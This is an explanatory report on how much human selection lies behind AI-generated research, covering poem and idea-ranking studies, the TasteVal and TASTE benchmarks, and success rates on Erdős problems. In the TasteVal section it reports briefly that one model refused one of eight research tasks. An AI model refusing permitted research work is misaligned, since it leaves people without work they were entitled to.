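The expert gains 12.5 points by choosing from 100 plans. Choosing from 1,000 would add another 3.7, but the expert could do as well with the original 100 by improving r from 0.5 to about 0.65. For someone who has to read every plan, improving their judgement is probably less work than reading 900 more. The eccentric editor has an r of zero and gains nothing from a batch of any size.

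Quality gained can also be used to compare the selector directly with a better model. If a new model's plans scored 72.5 on average, its first attempt would be as good, on average, as the expert's choice from 100 of the old model's plans. The expert could still improve on the new model's average by choosing among its plans, if they varied enough. If their standard deviation were 2 instead of 10, the expert would gain 2.5 points by choosing from 100 plans.

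The normal distribution is a strong assumption. Proofs are mostly either right or wrong, so the acceptance rate describes them better. A few research ideas may be worth far more than all the others. In the most extreme case, the best of 100 lies about seven standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for a normal distribution. The correlation can also fall as the batch grows. If some plans impress the selector because of a blind spot, a batch of 1,000 will contain more of them than a batch of ten.

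### A percentage for the human share of a text

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a score that needs only a prompt, the resulting text and a language model. It starts from the text's *self-information*, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the model would write this exact text without a prompt. With the prompt, the text is usually more probable, so its information falls. The size of the fall is the *mutual information* between the human input and the output. The score is the mutual information divided by the self-information:

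human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Here x is the human input (the prompt), y is the output, I(y) is the information in the output when the prompt is not known, and I(y|x) is the information that remains once it is known. If a text has 200 bits without the prompt and 80 with it, the prompt accounts for 120 of the 200 bits, and the score is 60%.

To test the score, the team collected 2,000 texts in each of four domains: news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They had models polish each full text or write a new one from only a summary, a title or a subject of a few words, though they didn't use subjects for poems. The models produced five outputs for each prompt. As expected, the scores were generally lower when the prompt contained less of the original.

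The team also asked three annotators which of two cases involved more human contribution. The majority agreed with the score in 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, but the team used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left out the closest calls. In a sample of real ChatGPT conversations, a request to rewrite a supplied story in the second person scored 92.9%, while a request for 50 words about an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 16.1%.

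These results suggest that the score tracks how much of a text was already in the prompt. It doesn't measure choices made after generation, because the formula doesn't include rejected outputs. A researcher who publishes the first draft and one who rejects 99 before publishing the same text get the same score. Selection can even lower the score. If the researcher prefers a more unusual draft, with ten more bits both with and without the prompt, the prompt still accounts for 120 bits, but out of 210 instead of 200, so the score falls from 60% to 57%.

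In principle, the formula could easily include selection. Keeping one draft in 100 makes the chosen text 100 times as probable, which reduces the remaining 80 bits to 73.4 and raises the score to 63%. This change is small, even though selection may have made the difference between a wrong proof and a correct one. Most of the 200 bits concern the exact wording, which matters little in a proof. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that editing, selecting and compiling AI outputs may be significant creative input, and warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

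Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) showed in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* how easily the score goes wrong. They asked models to write news articles from titles and to include eight random identifiers from the prompt, such as "PX-7A9-A11". With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 0.55 to 0.75. In a smaller comparison, articles with the identifiers scored higher than articles written from a summary of the key ideas. The same articles from another model averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the identifiers.

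This happens because the score weights each part of a text by how hard it is to predict. A random identifier is almost impossible to guess without the prompt and almost certain with it, so copying one earns a lot of credit. In an example from Amin and colleagues, an article's body has 400 nats of information and scores 0.40. Adding identifiers with 100 nats and a score of 0.95 raises the whole document's score to 0.51.

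A defender of the score could reply that the person did supply the identifiers. Amin and colleagues agree, and note that an identifier might be the most important part of a laboratory protocol. An identifier is worthless in a news story, however, and no calculation from probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

They also point out that a prompt doesn't show who worked out the claims in it. The person may have done so, or may have pasted them from an earlier conversation with a model. Any method that uses only the prompt and the output gives the same estimate in both cases, so in at least one of them its error is at least half of the contribution in question.

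### Counting effort

Effort is easier to record than information. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on developing the AI model of the same name, gives the ratio of agent actions to human prompts over the previous seven days for each of 22 people who worked on the model. Between 7 August and 4 September 2026, the daily median rose from 11.0 to 28.5, and the differences between people's ratios grew.

*Atria Dawn* warns against reading the rise in agent actions per prompt as growing autonomy, and argues that each human judgement now leads to more agent actions. The ratio also counts a prompt that says "continue" the same as one that changes the direction of the project, and it rises when an agent repeats a failing command 200 times. It can miss human selection entirely, because a person may read 100 results and choose one without writing a prompt.

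The same project also recorded who made decisions, based on participants' own accounts. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters. In the most common arrangement, at 55.4%, the AI proposed an option and a human selected it. These figures don't measure how selective the humans were, because someone who approves every proposal makes 100% of the final choices but adds zero bits.

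Another set of records suggests that people rarely rejected an agent's work outright. Of 627 main outputs, 95.9% entered the final product in some form. If we treat this as an acceptance rate, selection contributed only 0.06 bits per output, though this leaves out drafts that people discarded along the way. Substantial revision was common (56.5% of outputs), and in three-quarters of those cases the AI made the changes after human feedback. So people probably contributed more by explaining what was wrong than by choosing among finished outputs.

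*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) breaks human effort into specifying what one wants, checking outputs, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Automatic checks can reduce the checking and correcting, but a person still has to specify the goal unless the model can infer it. In one simulation, specifying a decision takes 1 unit of effort and checking it takes 0.05. Checking is then 5% of the total effort if the model can't infer anything about what the person wants, and 83% if it correctly infers 99% of it.

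The effort figures are assumptions, so the percentages aren't estimates of real work. But they show that checking can dominate human effort even when people check no more than before. A survey of researchers' time could therefore show that the share spent on checking has risen sharply only because the rest of the work has shrunk.

Effort is still worth recording, because it determines what research costs and how much of it people can do. But an hour of reading may either change which result gets published or confirm a choice a program would have made in a second.

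### The replacement test

The *replacement test* measures a selector's contribution by having a replacement choose from the same batch of outputs. The difference in quality between their choices is what the original selector contributed relative to the replacement.

In the example of 100 experiment plans, the expert's choice averages 72.5 points, the program's 67.5, and a random pick 60. The expert therefore contributes 12.5 points relative to chance but only 5 relative to the program. If another model could judge plans as well as the expert, the expert would contribute nothing relative to that model. The expert's choice carries the same number of bits in all these comparisons.

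The test deals with the earlier objections fairly well. Replacing the eccentric editor with a random pick loses nothing, so the editor's bits were worthless. Replacing the expert with Lean also loses nothing if the model writes its proofs in Lean and the formal statement is right. The test measures the loss from one specific change, so nobody has to divide the credit.

The right replacement for the selector depends on the question. A random pick tests whether selection mattered at all, and a program or model tests a claim that AI did the research by itself. Comparing an expert with an amateur shows whether the choice needed training. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), professional artists and laypeople chose among four AI-generated images after each attempt. The artists got better results overall, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how well they chose among the four.

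*Atria Dawn* took a first step towards testing the AI's contribution. Participants judged whether they could have completed their own part of each task without AI, with the same scope, quality and other resources. They considered 33.2% of 455 completed tasks infeasible without it. These judgments are guesses, and a proper replacement test would have had someone attempt the tasks without AI.

A proper test also needs a measure of quality that neither selector controls. If the expert's opinion is the standard, the expert will win every comparison. Proofs have an independent standard of correctness, and one could test experiment plans by running the experiments. For an essay or a research agenda, the best available measure may be a panel of other experts, who may share the first expert's blind spots.

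The researcher must also have kept the rejected outputs, and these are enough only if the selector made a single choice at the end. When each choice affects what the generator does next, as in lsusr's interview, a different selector would soon be choosing from different outputs. A fair test would then have to compare whole interviews.

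## What changes when the human selector is removed or replaced by a model?

A few research teams have tested replacing the human selector, or something close to it. An early experiment with poems replaced the person with a random draw, and readers found it noticeably easier to recognise the machine-written poems. Later experiments used a model instead. Models have mostly done worse than people at picking research proposals, but by 2026 the best one ran experiments more efficiently than experts on tasks that came with a score.

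### Poems picked by people and poems drawn at random

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, had GPT-2 continue poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse from their first two lines. One group of readers saw the continuations that the two researchers agreed were best, while another saw continuations drawn at random from the same outputs.

Each reader saw ten pairs of poems, each with one by a poet and one by GPT-2, and could earn €0.50 for telling which was which. The 185 readers got 6.55 pairs right on average when the GPT-2 poems were drawn at random and 5.37 when the researchers had picked them. Guessing would give an average of 5, so selection removed about three-quarters of the readers' advantage over guessing.

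Köbis and Mossink slightly overstated their result when they concluded that people cannot reliably tell hand-picked GPT-2 poems from professional ones. The score of 5.37 was close to significantly better than chance (p = 0.07), and their Bayesian analysis favoured guessing by less than two to one.

Selection did less to make readers like the poems. Another 384 readers chose the poem they preferred from each pair. They preferred the human poet's in 6.69 of ten pairs when GPT-2's poems were chosen at random and in 6.23 when the researchers picked them, so selection removed only about a quarter of the poets' lead. Perhaps GPT-2 produced more poems that could pass for human than good ones.

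The paper's first study shows why the random condition matters. It compared poems by a smaller version of GPT-2 with poems by amateur poets, and readers told them apart correctly 50.2% of the time. But the researchers had picked all the GPT-2 poems, so the result can't separate the model's skill at writing from their skill at choosing.

Later models needed less human selection. *People prefer AI poetry over Shakespeare*, a blog post by an app company, describes an experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, who used the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of each of ten famous poets. They discarded none, and readers reportedly still preferred the AI poems.

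### Research ideas ranked by a model or by a person

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a person with a model as the selector of research proposals. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models. Only about 200 ideas per topic remained after the team removed near-duplicates, so generating thousands more would have given the selectors few new ideas to choose from.

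The team then selected two sets of 49 AI ideas. For one, Claude compared proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the team took the top scorers. For the other, the first author, Chenglei Si, re-ranked the proposals by hand. For a third set, 49 human researchers wrote one idea each. A model rewrote all the ideas in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from.

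| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, re-ranked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The ideas the person selected scored higher than those the model selected on every measure, and by 0.49 points overall. Reviewers found AI ideas more novel than human ideas whether a person or the model did the selecting, but they rated the AI ideas significantly better overall only when a person had re-ranked them, and then only in some of the statistical tests.

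The person and the model each selected 49 ideas, and 17 were the same. Random selection from the 200 distinct ideas per topic would have produced about two matches, so the selections overlapped more than chance would predict but still mostly differed. The shared ideas add the same amount to both averages, so the whole difference between the averages comes from the other 32 ideas in each selection. Among those, the person's choices scored about 0.75 points higher on average than the model's.

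The study's main tests compare each set of AI ideas with the human ideas, but don't compare the two AI sets with each other. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the gap between the two AI sets at around two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. One person did all the re-ranking, and as the study's first author he presumably knew what the reviewers would be asked. The study also had no randomly selected set, so it doesn't show how much Claude's ranking improved on chance.

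Given pairs of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, one accepted and one rejected, Claude identified the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. When Si and colleagues later tested it on the ideas from their own study, it separated the reviewers' top quarter from their bottom quarter with 53.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But the reviewers were not a very reliable standard, since two halves of the group agreed only 56.1% of the time when the team compared their verdicts in the same way.

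### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study and wrote a short paper on it, spending 103 hours on average. AI had generated 24 of the ideas and people had written the other 19. 58 reviewers scored the results without knowing which ideas came from AI. The average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.38 before execution to 3.41 after, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.60 to 3.97. The AI ideas fell significantly further and ended up below the human ones, but with only 43 projects the final difference could be due to chance.

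Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that the method would work. After the experiments were run, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small or absent improvements. They had been impressed by one AI proposal's plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Human evaluation was replaced in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the result.

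The scores before the work barely predicted the scores after it. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. This correlation is close to the r in the formula for quality gained. If the true correlation is zero, choosing among written proposals gains nothing, no matter how many there are.

The true correlation may not be zero, because with 24 ideas a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with a true one of about 0.3. The AI ideas had also already been selected, which removes many of the obviously bad ones and makes the rest harder to rank. Still, Si's lead over Claude as a selector was in scores given before anyone had run an experiment, and it may have come from picking proposals that read well.

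### TasteVal puts a model in charge of the experiments

A researcher chooses a proposal once, but then must keep deciding which experiment to run next and which results to believe. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well people and models make these later decisions on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. They keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. In an example they published but did not use, the task is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about five billion in nine languages. The score is how well a small model trained on the selection predicts new text.

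A person or a model plays the Researcher, who describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and a separate instance of the same model checks its reports for research advice. The Researcher reads each report and designs the next experiment until the run has used 40 hours on one H100 (an Nvidia chip for AI work) or 120 hours have passed. The Researcher sees a validation score after each submission. The final result comes from a held-out test that the Researcher never sees.

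The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best of their attempts became the baseline. Each of 20 models made six attempts per task.

The main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If the best expert needed 40 GPU-hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This average covers seven of the eight tasks because Opus 5.5 refused one. Scoring the experts on the same seven hardly changes the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

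The model's lead is much smaller in final scores. On a scale where a simple starting solution is 0 and the best expert's result is 1, Opus 5.5 finished at 1.14. Its main advantage was reaching a similar result sooner. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have taken more than a year to double.

The human baseline also involves selection, because it uses the best of about three experts per task, whereas a model's score is the average of its six attempts. If experts' results are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above a typical expert. The comparison therefore favours the humans, and Opus 5.5 would probably beat a typical expert by more than it beats the baseline.

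TasteVal doesn't isolate selection, since the Researcher both thinks of the experiments and chooses among them, but the transcripts show one kind of choice that people made better. In the strongest human attempts, the expert first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, which had an average multiplier of 1.7, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. Neither side had radically new ideas to choose from. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label all of the experts' final submissions and 540 of the models', and it found no component new to the literature in any of them.

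The models also had scores to guide them, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested a variant of four tasks that withheld the scoring method and the validation scores. The Researcher had to find its own way to tell good submissions from bad. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts in the baseline had also worked with the score, so 0.54 doesn't mean that experts would beat Opus 5.0 if neither had one. But the drop is what one would expect if much of the selection had depended on the benchmark's scores.

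A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the earlier results of the same attempt. Assuming that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

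### Why picking the right answer is harder than producing it

A group of outputs can contain a correct answer that the selector doesn't recognise. If the model from earlier, whose proofs are correct 4% of the time, makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 98%. But picking one at random gives a correct proof only 4% of the time.

Suppose the selector is a second model that accepts 90% of correct proofs but also 10% of incorrect ones. If 4 of every 100 attempts are correct, it accepts on average 3.6 correct proofs and 9.6 incorrect ones, so only about 27% of the proofs it accepts are correct. Another 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a correct proof, but the expected share of correct proofs among those accepted would still be about 27%.

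| Share of attempts that are correct | Chance that 100 attempts include a correct one | Correct share of accepted proofs, if the judge accepts 10% of incorrect ones | The same, if it accepts 1% of incorrect ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | 27% | 79% |
| 1% | 63% | 8% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 8% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but its choices get much worse as the problem gets harder because there are more incorrect proofs for it to accept. A verifier such as Lean avoids this because it accepts no incorrect proofs. For questions with a short answer, a researcher can also take the model's most common answer, but this fails if a wrong answer is more common than the right one.

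Research proposals have no verifier, and models are still weak judges of them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could pick the proposal that an experienced researcher had preferred in each of 92 pairs, all on AI safety and written by Claude Opus 4.6. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than guessing. The team estimated that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

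Under the same normal assumptions, a judge who gets a share a of random pairs right has an r of sin(π × (a − 0.5)) in the quality formula. Fable 5's accuracy of 60% gives an r of 0.31, and the experts' 77% gives 0.75. Choosing from 100 proposals, a judge with Fable 5's accuracy would on average pick one 0.78 standard deviations above the mean, and a judge with the experts' accuracy would pick one 1.88 above.

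Both gains are probably too high, because the pairs in *TASTE* are unusually clear. *TASTE* kept only those in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time. *TASTE* also defines quality as another researcher's opinion, so it measures how well a model could stand in for the experts, not whether the experts pick better research.

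Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, and hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs that shared one. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the human researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and argued that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Claude Opus 5 was the newest model in the comparison, and Jaffe and Sherburn have since found that Opus 5.5 is better at choosing experiments.

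*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices between two candidate steps in long research and engineering tasks. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. A model got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, so one that guessed separately each time would score 25% rather than 50%.

A stricter test is to compare a model's judgments with the results when someone tried the ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models two AI research ideas and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found related papers. The paper attributes this to models needing preparation for the task before they can show their ability. Models predicted considerably better in TasteVal, but they were newer and could see earlier results from the same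 project.

### Where human selection still makes a measurable difference

People still have their clearest advantage in judging proposals before anyone has tried them. They lead the best model by 17 percentage points on *TASTE*, and Si's selection of ideas beat Claude's by half a point. Both leads depend on the opinions of other people, who are also fallible reviewers. When a score is available, as in TasteVal, the experts' lead disappears.

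People may also be better than models at choosing an approach. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study compared these with what people in those areas published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know the sources rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on chance of success. They gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that matched no human paper, which is evidence against the hope that models are finding good ideas people have overlooked.

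Selection probably explains part of this gap. The human papers describe ideas that somebody chose to pursue and that worked well enough to publish, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. A fairer comparison would include the ideas people had in 2025 and then dropped.

Several models could also share blind spots. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, and asked which direction to pursue next. Sometimes a model consistently preferred a different direction from the one the original researchers had named, and different models agreed on some of these preferences. Trehan and Chopra do not assume that the original researchers were right. But if models tend to favour the same directions, a second model is a weaker check on the first than a second person might be, even if each model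 is as good a judge as a person.

People still chose the problems in most of this work. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all eight of their tasks, Si and colleagues set the seven topics, and in some experiments with automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose and run alignment experiments) people chose the starting ideas too. To test replacing people in this role, a study would have to let a model pick the problem and then follow the research long enough to see whether the problem had been worth studying.

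## How many attempts lie behind AI solutions to open mathematical problems?

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, so a model's acceptance rate should be easier to measure in mathematics than in most fields. But Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, described much of the public evidence as severely biased, because people announce successes and not failures. They also frequently leave out the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate the rate, as well as the cost of the computing, how much people guided the model, and how far the solution overlaps with earlier literature.

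Readers can't tell how rarely the model succeeds if a paper doesn't report the attempts and costs, or whose ideas are in the proof if it doesn't report human guidance. If the model was trained on a paper that already contained the solution, the problem wasn't really open.

Tao wrote the disputed claim about AI as a template with blanks: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, complete some research-level tasks at some success rate. Announcements of solved problems usually specify the tool and the task, but not the expense, human supervision, or success rate.

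Two typical announcements, both from OpenAI in 2026, leave unclear how many problems the model attempted. In May the company reported that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to a statement in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company had been testing the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", which could mean ten problems or several hundred. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased model. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported a cost of under $2,000 for each result, but not how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*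 quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying "yes we did try other major problems without success".

All ten results came with Lean proofs, so the number of failures matters mainly for estimating how likely the model is to solve another problem. If OpenAI tried 20 problems, the model solved half of them and choosing which results to report added one bit of selection, whereas if it tried 1,000, the model solved 1% and that choice added 6.6 bits.

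### Seven hundred Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and several universities, provides a much fuller record. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists problems posed by Erdős. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, the team gave all 700 problems then marked "open" on the site to Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, checks it with a language-model verifier, and revises it.

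| What remained | Number | Who or what chose |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | Bloom's website |
| Possibly correct responses | 212 | Aletheia's verifier |
| Responses that people could clearly grade | 200 | Mathematicians |
| Technically correct responses | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 | Specialists in each field |
| Seemingly new solutions, some of them partial | 5 | Specialists, after searching the literature |

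Humans graded the responses in two steps. The first group, most of whom were not specialists in the relevant fields, narrowed the candidates quickly, accepting some mistakes, and passed 27 to a smaller group of specialists. The specialists consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but possibly not new. Because the final count of technically correct responses was 63, it must include some that the first group had set aside, presumably because they were correct but beside the point.

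The graders called 12 of the 212 responses ambiguous, for example because the question itself was open-ended. Of the other 200 responses, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask. Sometimes a mistake on Bloom's site or by Erdős himself had made the problem too easy. More often Aletheia had used a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term, because it had not been given the site's definitions.

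Of the 13 that remained, Aletheia found already published solutions to five. It correctly solved three more, but people later found earlier solutions in print. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of these, problem 1089, though the paper's authors seemed not to know that Erdős had asked the question. The other five solutions looked new, but three of them settle only one part of a problem with several parts. The remaining two, to problems 652 and 1051, are complete, though the solution to 652 follows immediately from known results.

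Searching the literature took longer than any other step and reduced the team's count of new solutions from nine to five. Feng and colleagues called their classification an upper bound on novelty, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an overview from November, puts the number of open problems that Aletheia solved on its own at four. The team's experts thought that none of the five solutions would make a research paper by itself and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. The solution to problem 1051 impressed them most, and Aletheia and human mathematicians later extended it into a paper.

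### Why 13 out of 700 is not a success rate

Aletheia produced new solutions to five of the 700 problems (0.7%), or two (0.3%) if only complete solutions count. The higher figure of 13 (1.9%) includes eight problems that had already been solved.

The denominator of 700 is also wrong. At least eight of the problems weren't open, and nobody knows how many others were already solved in overlooked papers. An unknown number were misstated, so Aletheia had no fair chance to solve the problems Erdős intended. And 700 is the number of problems, not attempts, because Aletheia could write and revise several drafts of each response before returning it.

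There may also be correct proofs that nobody found. The team didn't have enough experts to check the 488 responses that Aletheia's verifier rejected. If one in 50 of those had solved the intended problem, the total would have been about 23 successes instead of 13. The first group of human graders may also have missed some correct proofs.

Even a corrected rate would apply only to this list, which mixes famous problems with ones that almost nobody had looked at. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they settled had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The rate should be lower for a problem that ten mathematicians have already tried.

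In the study, people went through 212 responses to find 13 good ones, or one in 16. Five responses seemed new, or one in 42. Narrowing 700 problems to 13 good answers took 5.75 bits of selection, of which the verifier supplied 1.72 and people supplied 4.03. The title's "semi-autonomous" is fair, because a model did the first and easiest part of the selection and mathematicians did most of it.

Feng and colleagues emphasised these figures on Tao's advice. They also argued that people who say AI is accelerating science tend to present the cases where it saved time and leave out the hours experts spend on wrong proofs and on searches for earlier solutions.

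### Fixed lists and machine-checked proofs

A team can avoid most of the reading by accepting only proofs in Lean. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search agent on all 353 statements about Erdős problems then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source library of unsolved problems stated in Lean. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

Nine statements are not nine problems, however. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that they came from seven problems and unambiguously settled four. A fifth is also marked as solved on Bloom's site, though the answer depends on what "density" means in the question. The other two remain open, because the agent settled only two of three parts of one and a variant of the other. The 353 statements include parts and variants too, so they don't give a rate per problem. (Deciding what a formal statement stands for is one of the choices that people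 still make after a computer has checked the proof.)

The list also depended on which problems people had formalised. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty and in how hard people had tried to solve them. He therefore picked the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* himself, from 652 open ones, before any of the tested models had tried them under the benchmark's rules. He looked for the most interesting and apparently difficult problems, those that would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. This gave 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

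Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours. It works without human guidance or internet access, though it can search an offline collection of mathematics papers up to 2022. It must produce a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so it can also solve a task by disproving the conjecture.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 (about whether a graph can need infinitely many colours even though it is very close to needing only two) for $218, and proved problem 126 (about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers) for $247. The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) resolved none.

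GPT-6 Astra had also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, problem 1, which dates from 1931 and which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom had calculated its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At the real prices the disproof cost $405, so they left it out of the score, although it would probably have been the headline of a press release.

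They made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different settings, and reported them separately. Across all attempts, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, while all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or $44,000 per solution. The cheapest success was a disproof of problem 74 for $47. It would be true to say that an AI refuted a conjecture of Erdős for $47, but multiplying that figure by ten would greatly underestimate the cost of ten solutions.

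### What these rates mean in bits

The formula log₂(1/p) turns each rate into a number of bits.

| Study | Successes | Rate | Bits | Final selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, intended problem answered | 13 of 700 problems | 1.9% | 5.8 | Mathematicians |
| Aletheia, seemingly new solutions | 5 of 700 problems | 0.7% | 7.1 | Mathematicians |
| Formal search | 9 of 353 statements | 2.5% | 5.3 | Lean |
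| *FrontierMath Erdős*, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 conjectures | 2.9% | 5.1 | Lean |

The similar numbers don't show that the systems are similarly good, because the lists differ in difficulty and the successes range from finding an old paper to refuting a well-known conjecture. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI for formal mathematics, that a benchmark score and a solution to an open problem are different achievements rather than two levels on one scale. The counts are also small. If the 68 conjectures are a sample of similar ones, two successes are compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 10%, or 8.1 to 3.3 bits.

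When someone picks one draft from 100 answers to the same question, the bits measure selection among attempts. In these studies, each output answers a different question, so the bits measure how strongly successes were filtered from a list of problems. A 3% success rate could mean that the model solves any problem once in 34 tries, or that it always solves 3% of the problems and never solves the rest.

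The extra attempts in *FrontierMath Erdős* help to tell these apart:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Bits from choosing among attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 1.6 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 1.6 |
| 56 others, each tried two to five times | 0 of 172 | – |

If every conjecture had the same 3% chance of being solved on each attempt, the 172 attempts in the last row should have produced about five solutions, and solving problem 74 in all six attempts would have been practically impossible. With these budgets at least, the model could solve a few of the conjectures fairly reliably and most of them not at all. The 5.1 bits therefore come almost entirely from differences between the problems.

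This matters for what a missing denominator hides. Someone who announced the disproof of problem 74 and nothing else would have concealed 67 other conjectures, but perhaps not a single failed attempt at this one. The announcement would be a good guide to what the model does with problem 74 and a terrible guide to what it does with the next problem on the list. For problem 571, the same announcement would also have hidden two failures on the problem itself. (These per-problem rates are rough. Even six successes out of six are compatible with a true rate of about 60%, which would be 0.7 bits.)

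*FrontierMath Erdős* used Lean to determine which proofs to accept, so people did not select among the outputs, but they did choose the problems. Bloom kept about one in ten of those available, which is 3.3 bits of selection. He chose hard ones, which presumably lowered the score. Keeping the easiest tenth would have raised the score with the same number of bits.

### New solutions since the benchmark

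*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The 17 include Epoch AI's own solutions and those by others, with or without AI, so the total is not a score for any model. People outside Epoch AI could use any budget and try as often as they liked.

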